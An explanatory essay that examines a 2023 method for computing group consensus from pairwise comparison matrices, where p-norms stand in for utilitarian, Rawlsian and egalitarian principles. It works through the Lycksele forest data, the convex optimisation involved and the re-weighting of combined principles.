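# Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar on computing a consensus under multiple ethical principles

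## Consensus as the point closest to everyone's judgements

Group decision-making, a subject in operations research and economics, is the study of how several people with different preferences can arrive at one choice. For example, a council might pick a use for a plot of land, a committee might rank applicants, or residents might tell a planner what they want from a forest. When members disagree, someone has to combine their separate judgements into a collective one. The choice of calculation matters because different calculations favour different members.

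Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023), in *A general approach for computing a consensus in group decision making*, illustrate this with a town that can build either a car park or a bike lane. Most residents drive. Planners who want the largest total welfare build the car park, while planners who prioritise the worst-off group, here the cyclists, build the bike lane. The paper links the first aim, which it calls "maximum freedom", to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and the second, which it calls "maximum fairness", to John Rawls. However, a majority of drivers does not guarantee that the car park produces more total welfare, since each cyclist might gain far more from the lane than each driver gains from a parking space. With the paper's method, a group can move between the two aims by changing one number, p, and can also combine several aims in one calculation.

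Francisco Salas-Molina teaches at the Technical University of Valencia and works on decisions with multiple criteria, mostly in finance. Filippo Bistaffa and Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar are at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Bellaterra, near Barcelona. Bistaffa works on combinatorial optimisation for problems like ridesharing, and Rodríguez-Aguilar's interests include the ethics of artificial intelligence. The journal *Socio-Economic Planning Sciences* published their paper online on 26 July 2023, and Salas-Molina and colleagues posted the same text on the preprint server arXiv in January 2024.

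In this literature, "consensus" means the set of collective judgements closest to the individuals' judgements, under some definition of "closest". Nobody needs to have agreed to it or even seen it.

### What each person supplies

Each member of the group fills in a pairwise comparison matrix, a table with one row and one column for every option. The number in row j and column k shows how strongly that person prefers option j to option k. On the usual scale, which comes from the mathematician Thomas Saaty, 1 means that the two options matter equally, 3 means a weak preference, 5 a strong one, 7 a demonstrated one and 9 an absolute one. Fractions express the reverse preference, so a person who enters 5 for j against k should enter 1/5 for k against j.

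Filling in such a table takes more work than writing down a ranking. A ranking of m options has m entries, while a matrix has m² cells. Each person only has to answer m(m − 1)/2 questions, because the diagonal cells compare an option with itself and each remaining cell determines its mirror cell. That is 10 questions for five options and 66 for twelve. The forest planners in Nordström, Romero and colleagues, *Aggregation of preferences in participatory forest planning with multiple criteria* (2009), had twelve plans to compare and thought 66 questions per person impractical, so they asked people to compare a handful of criteria instead.

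The extra work provides information about the strength of preferences, which a ranking leaves out. A matrix can also record judgements that no ranking could, such as a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero of the Technical University of Madrid, whose approach the 2023 paper adopts, designed their version for people who answer this inconsistently. In *Inferring consensus weights from pairwise comparison matrices without suitable properties* (2007), they work through an example with four people and four objects. The first person rates object 1 against object 2 at 1/5 and object 2 against object 1 at 3. The method accepts both ratings unchanged, although consistency would require the second to be 5.

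The computation finds another matrix of the same shape, called the consensus. The residual for each person and cell is the absolute difference between that person's number and the consensus number. A social weight w multiplies each person's residuals and so sets how much influence that person or group has. In the four-person example, the ratings of object 1 against object 2 are 1/5, 3, 1 and 7. González-Pachón and Romero's utilitarian consensus for that cell is 2.11, which gives residuals of 1.91, 0.89, 1.11 and 4.89, or 8.8 in total. Any number from 1 to 3 gives the same total, so minimizing total disagreement does not always give a single answer.

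The consensus must also lie in a feasible set, F, which contains the constraints on an admissible answer. Salas-Molina and colleagues take over three versions of it:

- When people supply complete orderings, each option receives a score between 1 for the worst and m for the best, and the scores must add up to m(m + 1)/2, as they would in a true ranking.
- When people leave some options uncompared, the same limits apply to the consensus, but each person's data fix only a range for an option's score.
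- When people state strengths, each cell of the consensus must stay within the scale, from 1/9 to 9 on Saaty's.

These constraints are looser than they appear. Salas-Molina and colleagues note that F can be used to obtain a complete ranking, but in the first version a consensus that gives every option the same middling score also meets the conditions. Rankings that Nordström and colleagues computed under the same limits do contain ties. The third version does not require the consensus to be reciprocal, even though the individuals' judgements are assumed to be. In the four-person example, the consensus has 2.11 in one cell and 1 in its mirror cell. The looseness keeps F convex, meaning that any point on a straight line between two admissible answers is also admissible, and efficient solvers rely on that. Requiring strict rankings would leave only isolated points to choose from, and finding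 the best one is usually NP-hard, which in practice means that exact methods become too slow as the list of options grows.

### Bentham, Rawls and Marx as distances

Po-Lung Yu's *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973) already treated group choice as a distance problem. It starts from a "utopia point", at which every member gets the best result they could have had alone. That point is normally out of reach, so Yu defined the "group regret" of a decision as its distance from utopia and studied the decisions that minimize it for a family of distance functions. González-Pachón and Romero's *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011) adapted Yu's distances to pairwise comparison matrices. Utopia is then a consensus identical to everyone's own matrix, which is impossible if any two people's matrices differ. The adapted distances are between stated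 judgements instead of the levels of utility that Yu used.

The Madrid researchers González-Pachón and Romero began with rankings. Their 1999 paper, *Distance-based consensus methods*, offers a choice between minimising the total disagreement among committees and minimising the largest disagreement, plus a model that covers both. Their 2016 paper, *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, names these choices after philosophers, adds a third, and derives all three from the same distance function. The three are given below in the notation of the 2023 paper.

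Bentham's principle minimizes the weighted sum of all residuals, which is the case p = 1. Rawls's principle minimizes the largest weighted residual, which is the case p = ∞. Marx's principle, which stands for maximum equity, requires everyone's weighted residual to be the same. Among the points that satisfy this condition, the method chooses the one with the smallest total.

The three principles give different results for the cell with ratings 1/5, 1, 3 and 7. With equal weights, any value from 1 to 3 satisfies Bentham's principle. Rawls's principle, applied to this cell alone, gives 3.6, halfway between the extremes. No residual then exceeds 3.4, but the sum of the residuals rises from 8.8 to 10. No value satisfies Marx's principle, which requires equal residuals. Only 3.6 is equally far from 1/5 and 7, and it is 2.6 and 0.6 away from the other two ratings.

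That failure is general. If two people with equal weights give different ratings, only the midpoint is equally far from both, and a third person who gives a third rating cannot be at the same distance from it. So with equal weights, the condition can hold only if the group gives at most two different ratings on each comparison. With unequal weights, it can hold for more than two ratings only by coincidence. Salas-Molina and colleagues say only that a solution is unlikely to exist, which seems to understate the difficulty for a group of any size. The practical substitute is to minimise the differences between each pair of people's disagreements with the consensus and accept whatever inequality remains. With only two people, the midpoint satisfies all three principles, so the principles conflict only in groups of three or more.

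González-Pachón and Romero then combine the three measures using weights that sum to 1. They set one weight for Bentham's measure and another for Rawls's, and Marx's gets the remainder. Giving one measure a weight of 1 recovers its pure principle, and intermediate weights give compromises. They propose reading the weights as a "degree of sacrifice", meaning how far some principle has to be compromised for the group to reach the final consensus.

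The 2023 paper gives two definitions of the worst-off person under the Rawlsian principle. It first uses the largest single residual, then a few lines later uses the person's total residual over all comparisons. González-Pachón and Romero's 2007 model uses the total and protects the person for whom it is largest. The two definitions can identify different people. Suppose one person is off by 1 on twenty comparisons, and another is off by 4 on one comparison and satisfied on the rest. The first is worse off by total, 20 to 4, but the second is worse off by largest single residual, 4 to 1. The experiments in the 2023 paper use the largest single residual.

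### Why goal programming stopped at two values

The family includes a distance for every p from 1 upwards, but for years González-Pachón and Romero computed the consensus only for the two ends of that range because they used goal programming. In a handbook chapter, they trace this technique to a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson, who wanted a formula for executive pay and needed to minimise a sum of absolute deviations. Linear programming, the standard tool for optimising straight-line functions under straight-line constraints, cannot handle absolute values directly because they have a kink at zero.

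The remedy is to split each gap between a person's number and the consensus into two non-negative parts, a shortfall and an excess, at most one of which is above zero at the optimum. Their difference is the gap and their sum is the residual. For p = 1, the objective then becomes a plain sum that a linear program can minimise. (The 2023 paper restates this objective with a minus sign between the two parts, but its own identity requires a plus, which the 2007 paper has.) For p = ∞, the program adds a single variable, D, and minimises it subject to the constraint that nobody's disagreement exceeds D.

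Neither device helps with p = 2 or p = 3, because the residuals are then squared or cubed and the objective is no longer linear. Nordström and colleagues wrote that varying p generally leads to "unsolvable complex nonlinear and nonconvex programming problems". They instead varied a control parameter from 0 to 1, which shifts weight between the largest disagreement and the total. This gives compromises between the two ends, but not the ones that an intermediate p would define. However, Salas-Molina and colleagues point out that norms are convex functions, so with a convex F this particular problem is convex for every p from 1 up, and standard solvers can handle it.

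Methods still usually offer the two extremes, minimizing either the total deviation or the largest individual deviation. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026), for example, extends PROMETHEE II, a method that ranks options from pairwise comparisons, to groups. It provides a linear program for each extreme and warns that minimizing the total may spread the burden unevenly.

### Seven recreationists in Lycksele

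The 2016 and 2023 papers both draw on judgements from a real planning exercise, which covered 13,000 hectares of forest around Lycksele, a town in northern Sweden. People use the forest for timber, reindeer herding, hunting, fishing and walks. According to the project's summary report, Nordström, Öhman and Eriksson (2009), *Mångbruksplan för Lyckseles tätortsnära skog*, the municipality commissioned the work and paid 30% of the cost. A conservation grant covered half, and three forest companies contributed 5% each.

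The researchers sorted the stakeholders into four groups: timber producers, reindeer herders, environmentalists and recreationists. Each group compared only the criteria that mattered to its members. Fourteen people represented the recreationists, and the researchers obtained seven completed forms from this group, each comparing five criteria on Saaty's scale. The resulting seven 5 × 5 matrices are the test data. Some may not come from recreationists in the everyday sense, because the researchers counted the municipality as a member of every group.

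Nordström and colleagues computed several consensus matrices for the seven, with the worst-off person defined by total disagreement:

| Weight given to total disagreement | Total disagreement | Disagreement of the most displaced person |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.50, up to 1 | 130.15 | 26.00 |
| above 0.45, up to 0.50 | 130.55 | 25.60 |
| above 0, up to 0.45 | 132.55 | 23.60 |
| 0 | 157.74 | 23.60 |

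Reducing the most displaced person's disagreement by 9% raises the total by less than 2%. In the last row, the total has no weight, so the program minimizes only the most displaced person's disagreement. That person is no better off than in the row above, but the total is 25 points higher. The researchers discarded this solution.

The choice between the remaining solutions modestly changed the group's apparent preferences. The top criterion kept a weight of about 0.6 either way. When the calculation favoured the most displaced person, the third criterion's weight fell from 0.12 to 0.02 and the fifth's rose from 0.04 to 0.12.

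The data are an awkward test of ethical principles because the matrices record how seven people with broadly shared interests weigh five criteria. Their interests conflict much less than those of drivers and cyclists. The serious conflict in Lycksele was between the timber producers and everyone else, whose rankings of the twelve plans were nearly identical, and the seven recreationists were all on the same side. Nordström and colleagues even argued that the majority solution is the justified one within a single group, and they left the protection of minorities to the later step of combining the groups.

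## An ethical principle expressed as a single number

Salas-Molina and colleagues use one formula, whatever the value of p, for the distance between the individuals' judgements and the consensus:

Dₚ = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ (wᵢ · |Rⁱⱼₖ − Rˢⱼₖ|)ᵖ ]^(1/p), leaving out the cells where j = k

Here i runs over the n people, and j and k run over the m options. Rⁱⱼₖ is person i's rating of option j against option k, and Rˢⱼₖ is the unknown consensus rating for the same pair (S stands for society). The expression between the bars is the residual, and wᵢ is person i's social weight. The method searches F for the consensus that minimizes Dₚ. The paper negates the formula and calls the result a utility, so a smaller distance means a higher utility.

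The exponent sets how a large residual compares with several small ones. At p = 1, one residual of 4 adds as much to the total as four residuals of 1. At p = 2 it adds 16 and the four together add 4, and at p = 3 it adds 64 and they still add 4. As p grows, the largest residual makes up more of the total, and at p = ∞ the distance is the largest weighted residual. The final root returns the total to the units of the rating scale. It doesn't change which consensus is closest under a single p, but it matters when a group adds several principles together.

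### Five people and one comparison

Suppose that five people with equal weights compare one pair of options and give the ratings 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9.

| p | Consensus | Total disagreement | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 14.2 | 4.93 |
| 10 | 4.84 | 16.5 | 4.16 |
| ∞ | 5 | 17 | 4 |

The consensus is the median of the ratings at p = 1, their mean at p = 2, and the midpoint between the highest and lowest ratings at p = ∞.

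Each rating can be pictured as pulling the consensus towards itself with a force equal to its distance from the consensus raised to the power p − 1. At p = 1 every rating pulls equally hard, so the consensus settles where there are equal numbers of ratings on each side. At p = 2 the pull equals the distance, and at p = 3 it equals the distance squared. The consensus at p = 3 is about 4.07, where the four lower ratings pull down with a combined force of about 24.3 and the single 9 pulls up with the same force (4.93² ≈ 24.3).

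So the median doesn't depend on how extreme the fifth person's rating is. If that person had answered 3 instead of 9, the consensus at p = 1 would still be 2, while the consensus at p = ∞ would drop from 5 to 2. The consensus at p = ∞ depends only on the lowest and highest ratings, so the people who answered 2 and 3 could have given any rating from 1 to 9 without moving it from 5.

### Why a solver can handle every p

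A full set of matrices leads to the same kind of problem, only longer. Lemma 1 of the 2023 paper shows this by unrolling each person's matrix, row by row, into a column of m² numbers. It multiplies each column by that person's social weight and stacks the columns into one long vector, b. The unknown consensus, unrolled in the same way, becomes x. The matrix A consists of n identity matrices on top of one another, each multiplied by a social weight, so Ax contains one weighted copy of the consensus for each person. Ax − b is then the list of all the weighted gaps, and the task becomes:

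minimise ‖Ax − b‖ₚ, subject to F

For the five people above, x is a single number, A is a column of five ones, and b is the column 1, 1, 2, 3, 9. For the forest data, x has 25 entries and b has 175.

This is ℓp-norm approximation, a standard problem with uses unrelated to ethics. In one of the interpretations in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*, b is a set of measurements containing errors, and the solution is the most plausible value of whatever was measured. An engineer can fit a line to noisy data at p = 1 without accepting Bentham's utilitarianism, so the ethical labels need some support from outside the formula.

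The problem is convex whenever F is convex. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Norms are convex because the norm of a weighted average of two lists is never larger than the same weighted average of their norms. Ax − b is a linear function of x plus a constant, so the distance is also convex in x.

Because the problem is convex, a solver cannot get stuck at a consensus that no small change would improve while a better one exists elsewhere in F. A short step along the straight line towards the better one would stay inside F and reduce the distance. There is only one closest consensus when p is strictly between 1 and ∞, but there can be ties at p = 1 and p = ∞, since convexity alone does not guarantee a unique answer.

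With ratings of strength, F limits each cell separately, so for any finite p the problem splits into one small problem per cell. With equal weights, a spreadsheet could find the consensus by taking each cell's median at p = 1 or its mean at p = 2. A solver is more useful when the constraints link the cells, as they do for rankings, or when a group combines several principles.

For values of p between 1 and ∞, Salas-Molina and colleagues use second-order cone programming, a kind of optimisation whose constraints can keep the ordinary length of a vector (its ℓ2 norm) below another variable. It can also express constraints of the form u² ≤ v·w, where v and w are not negative. Blanco, Magron and Martínez-Antón (2025) describe in *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* how to rewrite a limit on a p-norm as a finite set of such constraints when p is a fraction or whole number above 1.

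The case p = 3 shows how this works. Let z be an upper bound on the norm, which the solver minimizes, and let r be the size of one residual. Each residual gets its own variable t, with r³ ≤ z²·t, and these variables add up to at most z. The cubes of the residuals then add up to at most z³, which is equivalent to a norm of at most z. The solver can't handle the cubic constraint directly, but two quadratic ones can replace it: r² ≤ z·u and u² ≤ r·t, where u is an extra variable. Squaring the first and substituting the second gives r⁴ ≤ z²·r·t, and dividing by r gives the cubic constraint. When p is a whole number, the number of quadratic constraints per residual grows only with the logarithm of p, from two at p = 3 to nine at p = 500, so high values of p remain practical.

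### Ten values of p on the forest data

Salas-Molina and colleagues applied the method to the seven recreationists' matrices for p = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 10, 50, 100, 500 and ∞. At p = 1 the mean residual was 1.05 and the largest was 6. At p = 2 the mean rose to 1.20 and the largest fell to 4.57. The largest residual kept falling as p increased, reaching 4 at p = ∞. On Saaty's scale, a smallest possible maximum of exactly 4 means that the ratings for at least one comparison ranged from 1 to 9.

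Moving from p = 1 to p = 2 thus achieved about 70% of the possible reduction in the largest residual and raised the mean by 14%. The results follow the pattern approximation theory would suggest. The lecture slides *Data fitting, approximation, and estimation* show that p = 1 produces many residuals at or near zero and the widest spread, while p = ∞ produces the narrowest spread.

The reported means somewhat understate the disagreement because they average over all 175 entries, including 35 that compare a criterion with itself, where nobody can disagree. Over the other 140, the mean residual is about 1.32 at p = 1 and 1.50 at p = 2. The smallest total disagreement in the 2023 paper is 184.17, but the earlier study by Nordström and colleagues reported 130.15 for the same group. The two calculations cannot have added up the same residuals, and the difference is unexplained.

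Salas-Molina and colleagues found little difference between the distributions of residuals from p = 3 upwards, and they concluded that any such p is "not significantly different" from p = ∞. They based this on box plots, not a statistical test, and they warn that other data might behave differently. Some convergence is guaranteed, since with seven equally weighted people and ratings of strength, the largest residual is at most 7^(1/p) times the best possible value, an excess of 4% at p = 50 and 21% at p = 10. But the bound allows an excess of 91% at p = 3, so it doesn't guarantee the early convergence in Lycksele, which is specific to those seven people. In the five-person example, the largest residual at p = 3 is still 23% above the minimum.

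The paper also describes the p = 2 consensus as the one with the "most homogeneous" differences across individuals, because its residuals had the lowest variance in the forest data (1.45, against 2.47 at p = 1). This does not hold in general, because p = 2 minimises the average squared residual, which can be small even when the residuals are unequal. For the five people above, the variance of the residuals is 3.58 at p = 2 but only 0.64 at p = ∞, where three of the five are off by exactly 4.

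### When p = 1 is utilitarian

Minimising the sum of residuals gives the largest total welfare only if each person's loss is proportional to the distance between their rating and the consensus, at the same rate for everyone. Someone whose rating is 4 points from the consensus then loses four times as much as someone whose rating is 1 point away.

But someone may hardly notice a consensus slightly off their own view and strongly resent one that is far from it. If losses grow with the square of the distance, the group in the five-person example loses 52 units of welfare in total under the median and 44.8 under the mean. A utilitarian would then choose the mean, which is the consensus at p = 2. If losses grow with distance to the power q, the sum of utilities is highest at p = q, so any finite p can be the utilitarian choice for some group.

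The same consensus therefore fits more than one ethical description. A group that settles on 3.2 may be utilitarian with squared losses, or it may have proportional losses and give extra weight to the people who lose most. We cannot distinguish the two from pairwise comparison matrices, which record how strongly people prefer one option to another but not how much they would mind being overruled.

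The rating scale also creates a difficulty, because the same disagreement can produce residuals of different sizes. Suppose a person rates j against k at 5, and so k against j at 1/5, while the consensus ratings are 3 and 1/3. The first residual is 2 and the second is 2/15, a fifteenth of the size. Whether losses are proportional to distance therefore depends partly on whether someone asked the person to compare j with k or k with j.

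This can change the answer. The mirror ratings of the five people are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/9. At p = 1 their consensus is 1/2, which agrees with the 2 in the original cell. At p = ∞ it is 5/9, which implies a preference of 1.8 for the first option over the second, but the original cell gives 5. On Saaty's scale, 5 is a strong preference and 1.8 is less than a weak one. The median gives consistent results when the number of people is odd, because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the ratings and leaves the same person's rating in the middle.

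### The worst-off person and the worst single entry

At p = ∞, the distance formula limits the largest single residual rather than the largest total residual for any one person, which can leave everybody worse off.

Three people might judge three comparisons as (6, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0) and (0, 0, 6). Zero isn't on Saaty's scale, but adding 1 to every number would put the example there without changing any residual. The ratings on each comparison range from 0 to 6, so p = ∞ gives the consensus (3, 3, 3). Each person then differs from the consensus by 3 on every comparison, for a total disagreement of 9. With the consensus (0, 0, 0), each person differs by 6 on one comparison and agrees exactly on the other two, for a total of 6.

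If we measure how badly off people are by their total disagreement, the supposedly Rawlsian consensus, (3, 3, 3), leaves all three people worse off than (0, 0, 0), which the method computes at p = 1. Someone could defend (3, 3, 3) by arguing that one severe defeat is worse than three moderate ones, but that is a claim about how to combine one person's losses, which Rawls's concern for the worst-off does not settle.

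The older goal-programming version (equation 11 in the 2023 paper), which uses each person's total, would choose (0, 0, 0) here. *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* also takes the maximum over people, but it measures how far each person must revise their own preference settings for a given option to come first, rather than their distance from a shared judgement. In its example, three people look for a city that all could rank first. Stockholm needs almost no revision. Of the others, Hong Kong needs the smallest total revision, 2.20, but one person would have to make 1.90 of it. Atlanta needs 2.34 in total, but no one would have to make more than 0.94 of it.

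Research on fairness in machine learning, which also uses one number per person or group, gives the family of p values a firmer basis. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) starts from axioms for combining the harms that different parts of a population suffer. It proves that only power means, which are p-norms turned into averages, satisfy these axioms, and that p must be at least 1 for the measure to count as fair. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) adds that minimising a power mean always rewards a more equal distribution of harm when p is strictly between 1 and ∞, but that this incentive is weaker at p = 1 and p = ∞.

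These results would support a version of the consensus that first totals each person's residuals and then applies p across people. That problem is also convex, so the method would keep its main computational advantage. The consensus would be the same as before at p = 1, but it could differ at every higher p.

### Disagreement as a stand-in for disadvantage

Even if it counted by person, the formula would still differ from Rawls's principle. Rawls wrote about how a society's basic institutions distribute goods such as income, opportunities and liberties, and argued that inequalities in income and wealth must benefit the least advantaged to be just. In the consensus calculation, the worst-off person is the one whose opinions are furthest from the collective opinion. That could be a wealthy landowner with unusual views on forestry, while a poor resident who agrees with the majority would count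 as well off.

The town's cyclists are badly off because they have no safe route, and they would be just as badly off if they had filled in their forms like everyone else. Yu's original distances were between levels of utility, so the ethical names fit that version better. The name "maximum freedom" for p = 1 is harder to justify, since nothing in the formula measures freedom, and it was Rawls who gave equal basic liberties priority over economic gains.

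Salas-Molina and colleagues claim less than the labels suggest. They call the p-metric a "proxy" for an ethical principle, say that the choice of p "may be open to debate", and regard only the values 1, 2 and ∞ as having a clear meaning. The proxy does preserve one real feature of the philosophical dispute, which is whether many small losses can outweigh one large loss. It is less clear why a council should care about that when the losses are distances between numbers on a form.

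The paper compares p with the inequality-aversion parameter that the economist Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970, and calls p a "degree of utilitarian aversion". Raising Atkinson's parameter makes a measure of income inequality more sensitive to the incomes of the poorest, much as raising p gives more weight to the largest residuals. But Atkinson's parameter applies to income, which nearly everyone wants more of. A residual is a comparable measure of welfare only if we also assume that the same distance from the consensus harms everyone equally.

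## Several ethical principles in one consensus

A group may not want to commit itself to a single value of p. Salas-Molina and colleagues give two reasons for combining several. The members may hold different ethical principles, or the group may want a trade-off, for example between low total disagreement and a low worst case. They mention three groups that support three principles, where each principle counts in proportion to the size of its group. (Another option is to give up on a single answer: *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) presents a way to compute separate agreements for subgroups whose values diverge.)

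The method combines principles by adding their norms:

minimise Σₚ λₚ · ‖Ax − b‖ₚ, subject to F

The sum runs over the chosen values of p, and the principle weight λₚ is the importance the group gives to each value. A, x and b are the same as before, so each term measures the same residuals in a different way. People who support p = ∞ therefore influence how the method counts everyone's residuals, but they get no special protection for their own.

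Finding the consensus under several principles is equivalent to solving this problem (Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper). The proof is one line long because Lemma 1 already covers each term. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, so the same solvers work. Salas-Molina and colleagues found only one earlier method for several norms at once, by Samejima and Matsushita (2016). It adds powers of the norms instead of the norms, ignores the constraints in F, and may not converge when p is 3 or more.

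The new sum allows any values of p, whereas the mixture by González-Pachón and Romero used only p = 1 and p = ∞. But their mixture also included Marx's principle, which the new sum leaves out because no value of p corresponds to it.

### Why equal weights give the p = 1 answer

With the forest data, giving p = 1 and p = ∞ the same λ produces exactly the p = 1 consensus rather than one between the two. Its total disagreement is 184.17 and its largest residual is 6, which add up to 190.17. Another consensus lowers the largest residual to 4 but raises the total disagreement to 197.39, so the sum rises to 201.39.

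Salas-Molina and colleagues attribute this to the much larger size of the total. But the sizes matter less than how much the total must rise to lower the largest residual by one point. In the forest data, the total rises by 13.22 when the largest residual falls by 2 points, an average of 6.6 per point, while the plain sum gives equal weight to a point of each.

The same thing happens in any group with equal social weights and ratings of strength. Suppose the number of people is odd and the consensus on some comparison is the median. Moving it a short way takes it further from more people than it brings it closer to, so the total rises by at least the distance moved, while the largest residual falls by at most that distance. With an even number of people, the p = 1 consensus may be a range instead of a point, and moving outside the range raises the total even more. So no consensus has a lower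 plain sum than the best p = 1 consensus, and p = ∞ can at most break ties.

The 2009 forest study by Nordström and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the rate at which the group's interest is traded against that of the worst-off person. They described their control parameter as this marginal rate of substitution. In each of the three solutions they kept for the recreationists, the total and the worst-off person's share of it add up to 156.15. The three solutions therefore tie when the two terms have equal weights, even though the total is at least five times the worst-off person's share.

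A similar mixture of p = 1 and p = ∞, also without correction for scale, appears in a review of financial planning models by Salas-Molina, Pla-Santamaria and colleagues (2022), *Implications of Parameter Selection in Dynamic Multiobjective Models in Economics and Finance*.

### Dividing each norm by its best value

The 2023 paper's remedy is re-weighting, which has three steps:

1. Solve the problem for each principle alone and record the best value it reaches, η.
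2. Divide each principle's norm by its own η.
3. Minimise the sum of the divided norms, subject to F.

Each divided norm is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the consensus is as good under that principle as it would be if that principle were used alone. Combining three principles requires solving four problems, which are all convex if F is convex.

For the five people who gave the ratings 1, 1, 2, 3 and 9, the best total is 10, at a consensus of 2, and the best maximum is 4, at a consensus of 5. The plain sum of total and maximum is 17 at both 2 and 3, and 21 at 5. After re-weighting, a consensus of 2 scores 10/10 + 7/4 = 2.75 and a consensus of 5 scores 17/10 + 4/4 = 2.70. The lowest possible score is 11/10 + 6/4 = 2.60, at a consensus of 3, so re-weighting produces a compromise between the two principles.

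Salas-Molina and colleagues tried every combination of 1, 2 and ∞ on the seven recreationists' matrices. Each cell below lists the largest residual, the mean residual and the variance of the residuals.

| Principles | Plain sum | Re-weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 / 1.05 / 2.47 | same |
| 2 | 4.57 / 1.20 / 1.45 | same |
| ∞ | 4.00 / 3.03 / 1.75 | same |
| 1 and 2 | 6.00 / 1.05 / 2.47 | 5.78 / 1.10 / 1.88 |
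| 1 and ∞ | 6.00 / 1.05 / 2.47 | 4.00 / 1.13 / 1.92 |
| 2 and ∞ | 4.00 / 1.21 / 1.45 | 4.00 / 1.21 / 1.45 |
| 1, 2 and ∞ | 6.00 / 1.05 / 2.47 | 4.00 / 1.15 / 1.70 |

Every plain sum that includes p = 1 gives the same result as p = 1 alone. Re-weighting changes all three of those rows, so it solves the problem Salas-Molina and colleagues set out to solve. They go further and call the re-weighted results a "balanced mix" of the separate principles.

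### The p = ∞ solution is not unique

With p = ∞ alone, the mean residual is almost three times as high as at p = 1, but egalitarianism does not require so high a mean. Three of the re-weighted combinations reach the same maximum residual of 4 with means between 1.13 and 1.21, so they solve the p = ∞ problem equally well. The solver happened to return a solution with a much higher mean.

This can happen because only the comparisons with the widest spread of ratings determine the smallest possible maximum distance. Where the ratings run from 1 to 9, the consensus has to be 5. On any other comparison, it can be anything within 4 points of every rating. Even if all seven people answered 1, a consensus of 5 would still be optimal at p = ∞.

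Some of the average residual of 3.03 must come from the diagonal cells. If the 35 diagonal residuals were all zero, the other 140 would have to average 3.78, and the variance over all 175 would be at least 2.29, but the reported variance is 1.75. So the solver must have moved some diagonal entries away from the value that all seven people share. The original distance formula leaves out the diagonal, but the long vectors in Lemma 1 include it. Including it is harmless for finite p, because any gap on the diagonal would add to the distance, but at p = ∞ a gap of up to 4 adds nothing.

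Nordström and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty in all three groups for which they computed a consensus. For the timber producers, minimising only the worst-off person's disagreement gave a total disagreement of 32.87, while another solution had the same worst case and a total of 19.94.

A group that wants the egalitarian consensus should therefore add a second step and choose the solution with the lowest total among those with the lowest maximum. In the forest data, re-weighting p = 1 and p = ∞ together finds this solution. The result has the lowest possible maximum, and no other consensus with that maximum has a lower total, because it would have had a better score. The total of 197.39 is 7% above the minimum, so egalitarianism raises the total for these seven people by 7% rather than the 188% implied by the printed p = ∞ row.

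### Equal terms and equal influence

Salas-Molina and colleagues test for balance with Ψ, the variance of the weighted terms in the sum. For p = 1 and p = ∞, Ψ is 7,936 in the plain sum and 0.001 after re-weighting. They take the low value to mean that the principles contribute almost equally.

Ψ depends on the size of the terms, which is a poor guide to their influence on the consensus. For the combination of 2 and ∞, the two terms in the plain sum are about 22.54 and 4, and Ψ is 85.93. Re-weighting brings both terms close to 1 and Ψ close to zero, but the largest residual, the mean and the variance stay the same to at least five decimal places. The smaller term already had all the influence it could have, because the largest residual was at its minimum of 4. Dividing every λ by 1,000 would also make Ψ a million times smaller without changing the consensus.

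The paper's other evidence is that each combination improves on its components. Combining p = 1 and p = ∞ gives a lower largest residual than p = 1 alone and a lower mean than p = ∞ alone. The comparison of means is weak evidence because the p = ∞ row is one arbitrary choice among many solutions, and almost any sensible consensus would have a mean below 3.03.

It is more informative to ask how far each principle ends up from the best it could do alone. The published means and variances are enough to work this out for the re-weighted results:

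| Principles | Total above its minimum | ℓ2 norm above its minimum | Largest residual above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 44.6% |
| 1 and ∞ | 7.2% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 2 and ∞ | 14.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 1, 2 and ∞ | 8.9% | 2.1% | 0% |

Only the combination of p = 1 and p = 2 is a compromise in the ordinary sense, because the result is optimal for neither principle. Whenever p = ∞ is included, the result is optimal for p = ∞, and the other principles only determine which of its optimal solutions is selected. In the plain sum of 1 and ∞, p = 1 dominated in the same way, so re-weighting that pair reversed the dominance but did not remove it.

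That outcome may still be reasonable. Many people would accept a 7% higher total to cut the largest residual by a third. But they would accept it because the increase is small in Lycksele, and it might be larger in another group.

### An exchange rate that nobody chose

For p = 1 and p = ∞, the re-weighted sum is the total disagreement divided by 184.17 plus the largest residual divided by 4. Multiplying the sum by 184.17 leaves the consensus unchanged and gives the total disagreement plus 46 times the largest residual. The method can therefore add up to 46 points of total disagreement to lower the largest residual by one point. In the forest data, each one-point reduction added only 6.6 points on average, which helps explain why the largest residual fell to 4.

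The rate of 46 follows from a decision to treat a 1% loss, relative to the best value, as equally bad under every principle. Nobody in Lycksele chose the number, and it changes with the data. If the best possible maximum had been 2 with the same best total, the rate would have been 92.

Other ways of scaling give very different rates. In an engineering lecture at MIT, de Weck and Willcox scale each objective by the range between its best and worst values among the separate optima. In the forest data, the total ranges from 184.17 to 197.39 and the largest residual from 4 to 6, which gives a rate of 6.6. At that rate the two extreme solutions score the same, and because the problem is convex, a consensus halfway between them does at least as well. This method would therefore allow an intermediate answer, but it depends on having the right p = ∞ solution. With the printed one, whose total is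 529.69, the rate would be 173.

Re-weighting has a clear advantage over the plain sum because its result doesn't depend on the size of the group as such. If every member had an identical twin, the total disagreement would double and the ℓ2 norm would grow by a factor of √2, but the largest residual would stay the same. The best values would grow in the same proportions, so the re-weighted consensus would not change. The plain sum would lean further towards p = 1 or p = 2. Even the combination of 2 and ∞, which works without re-weighting for seven people, would stop reaching the lowest maximum by the time there were 76 copies of each person.

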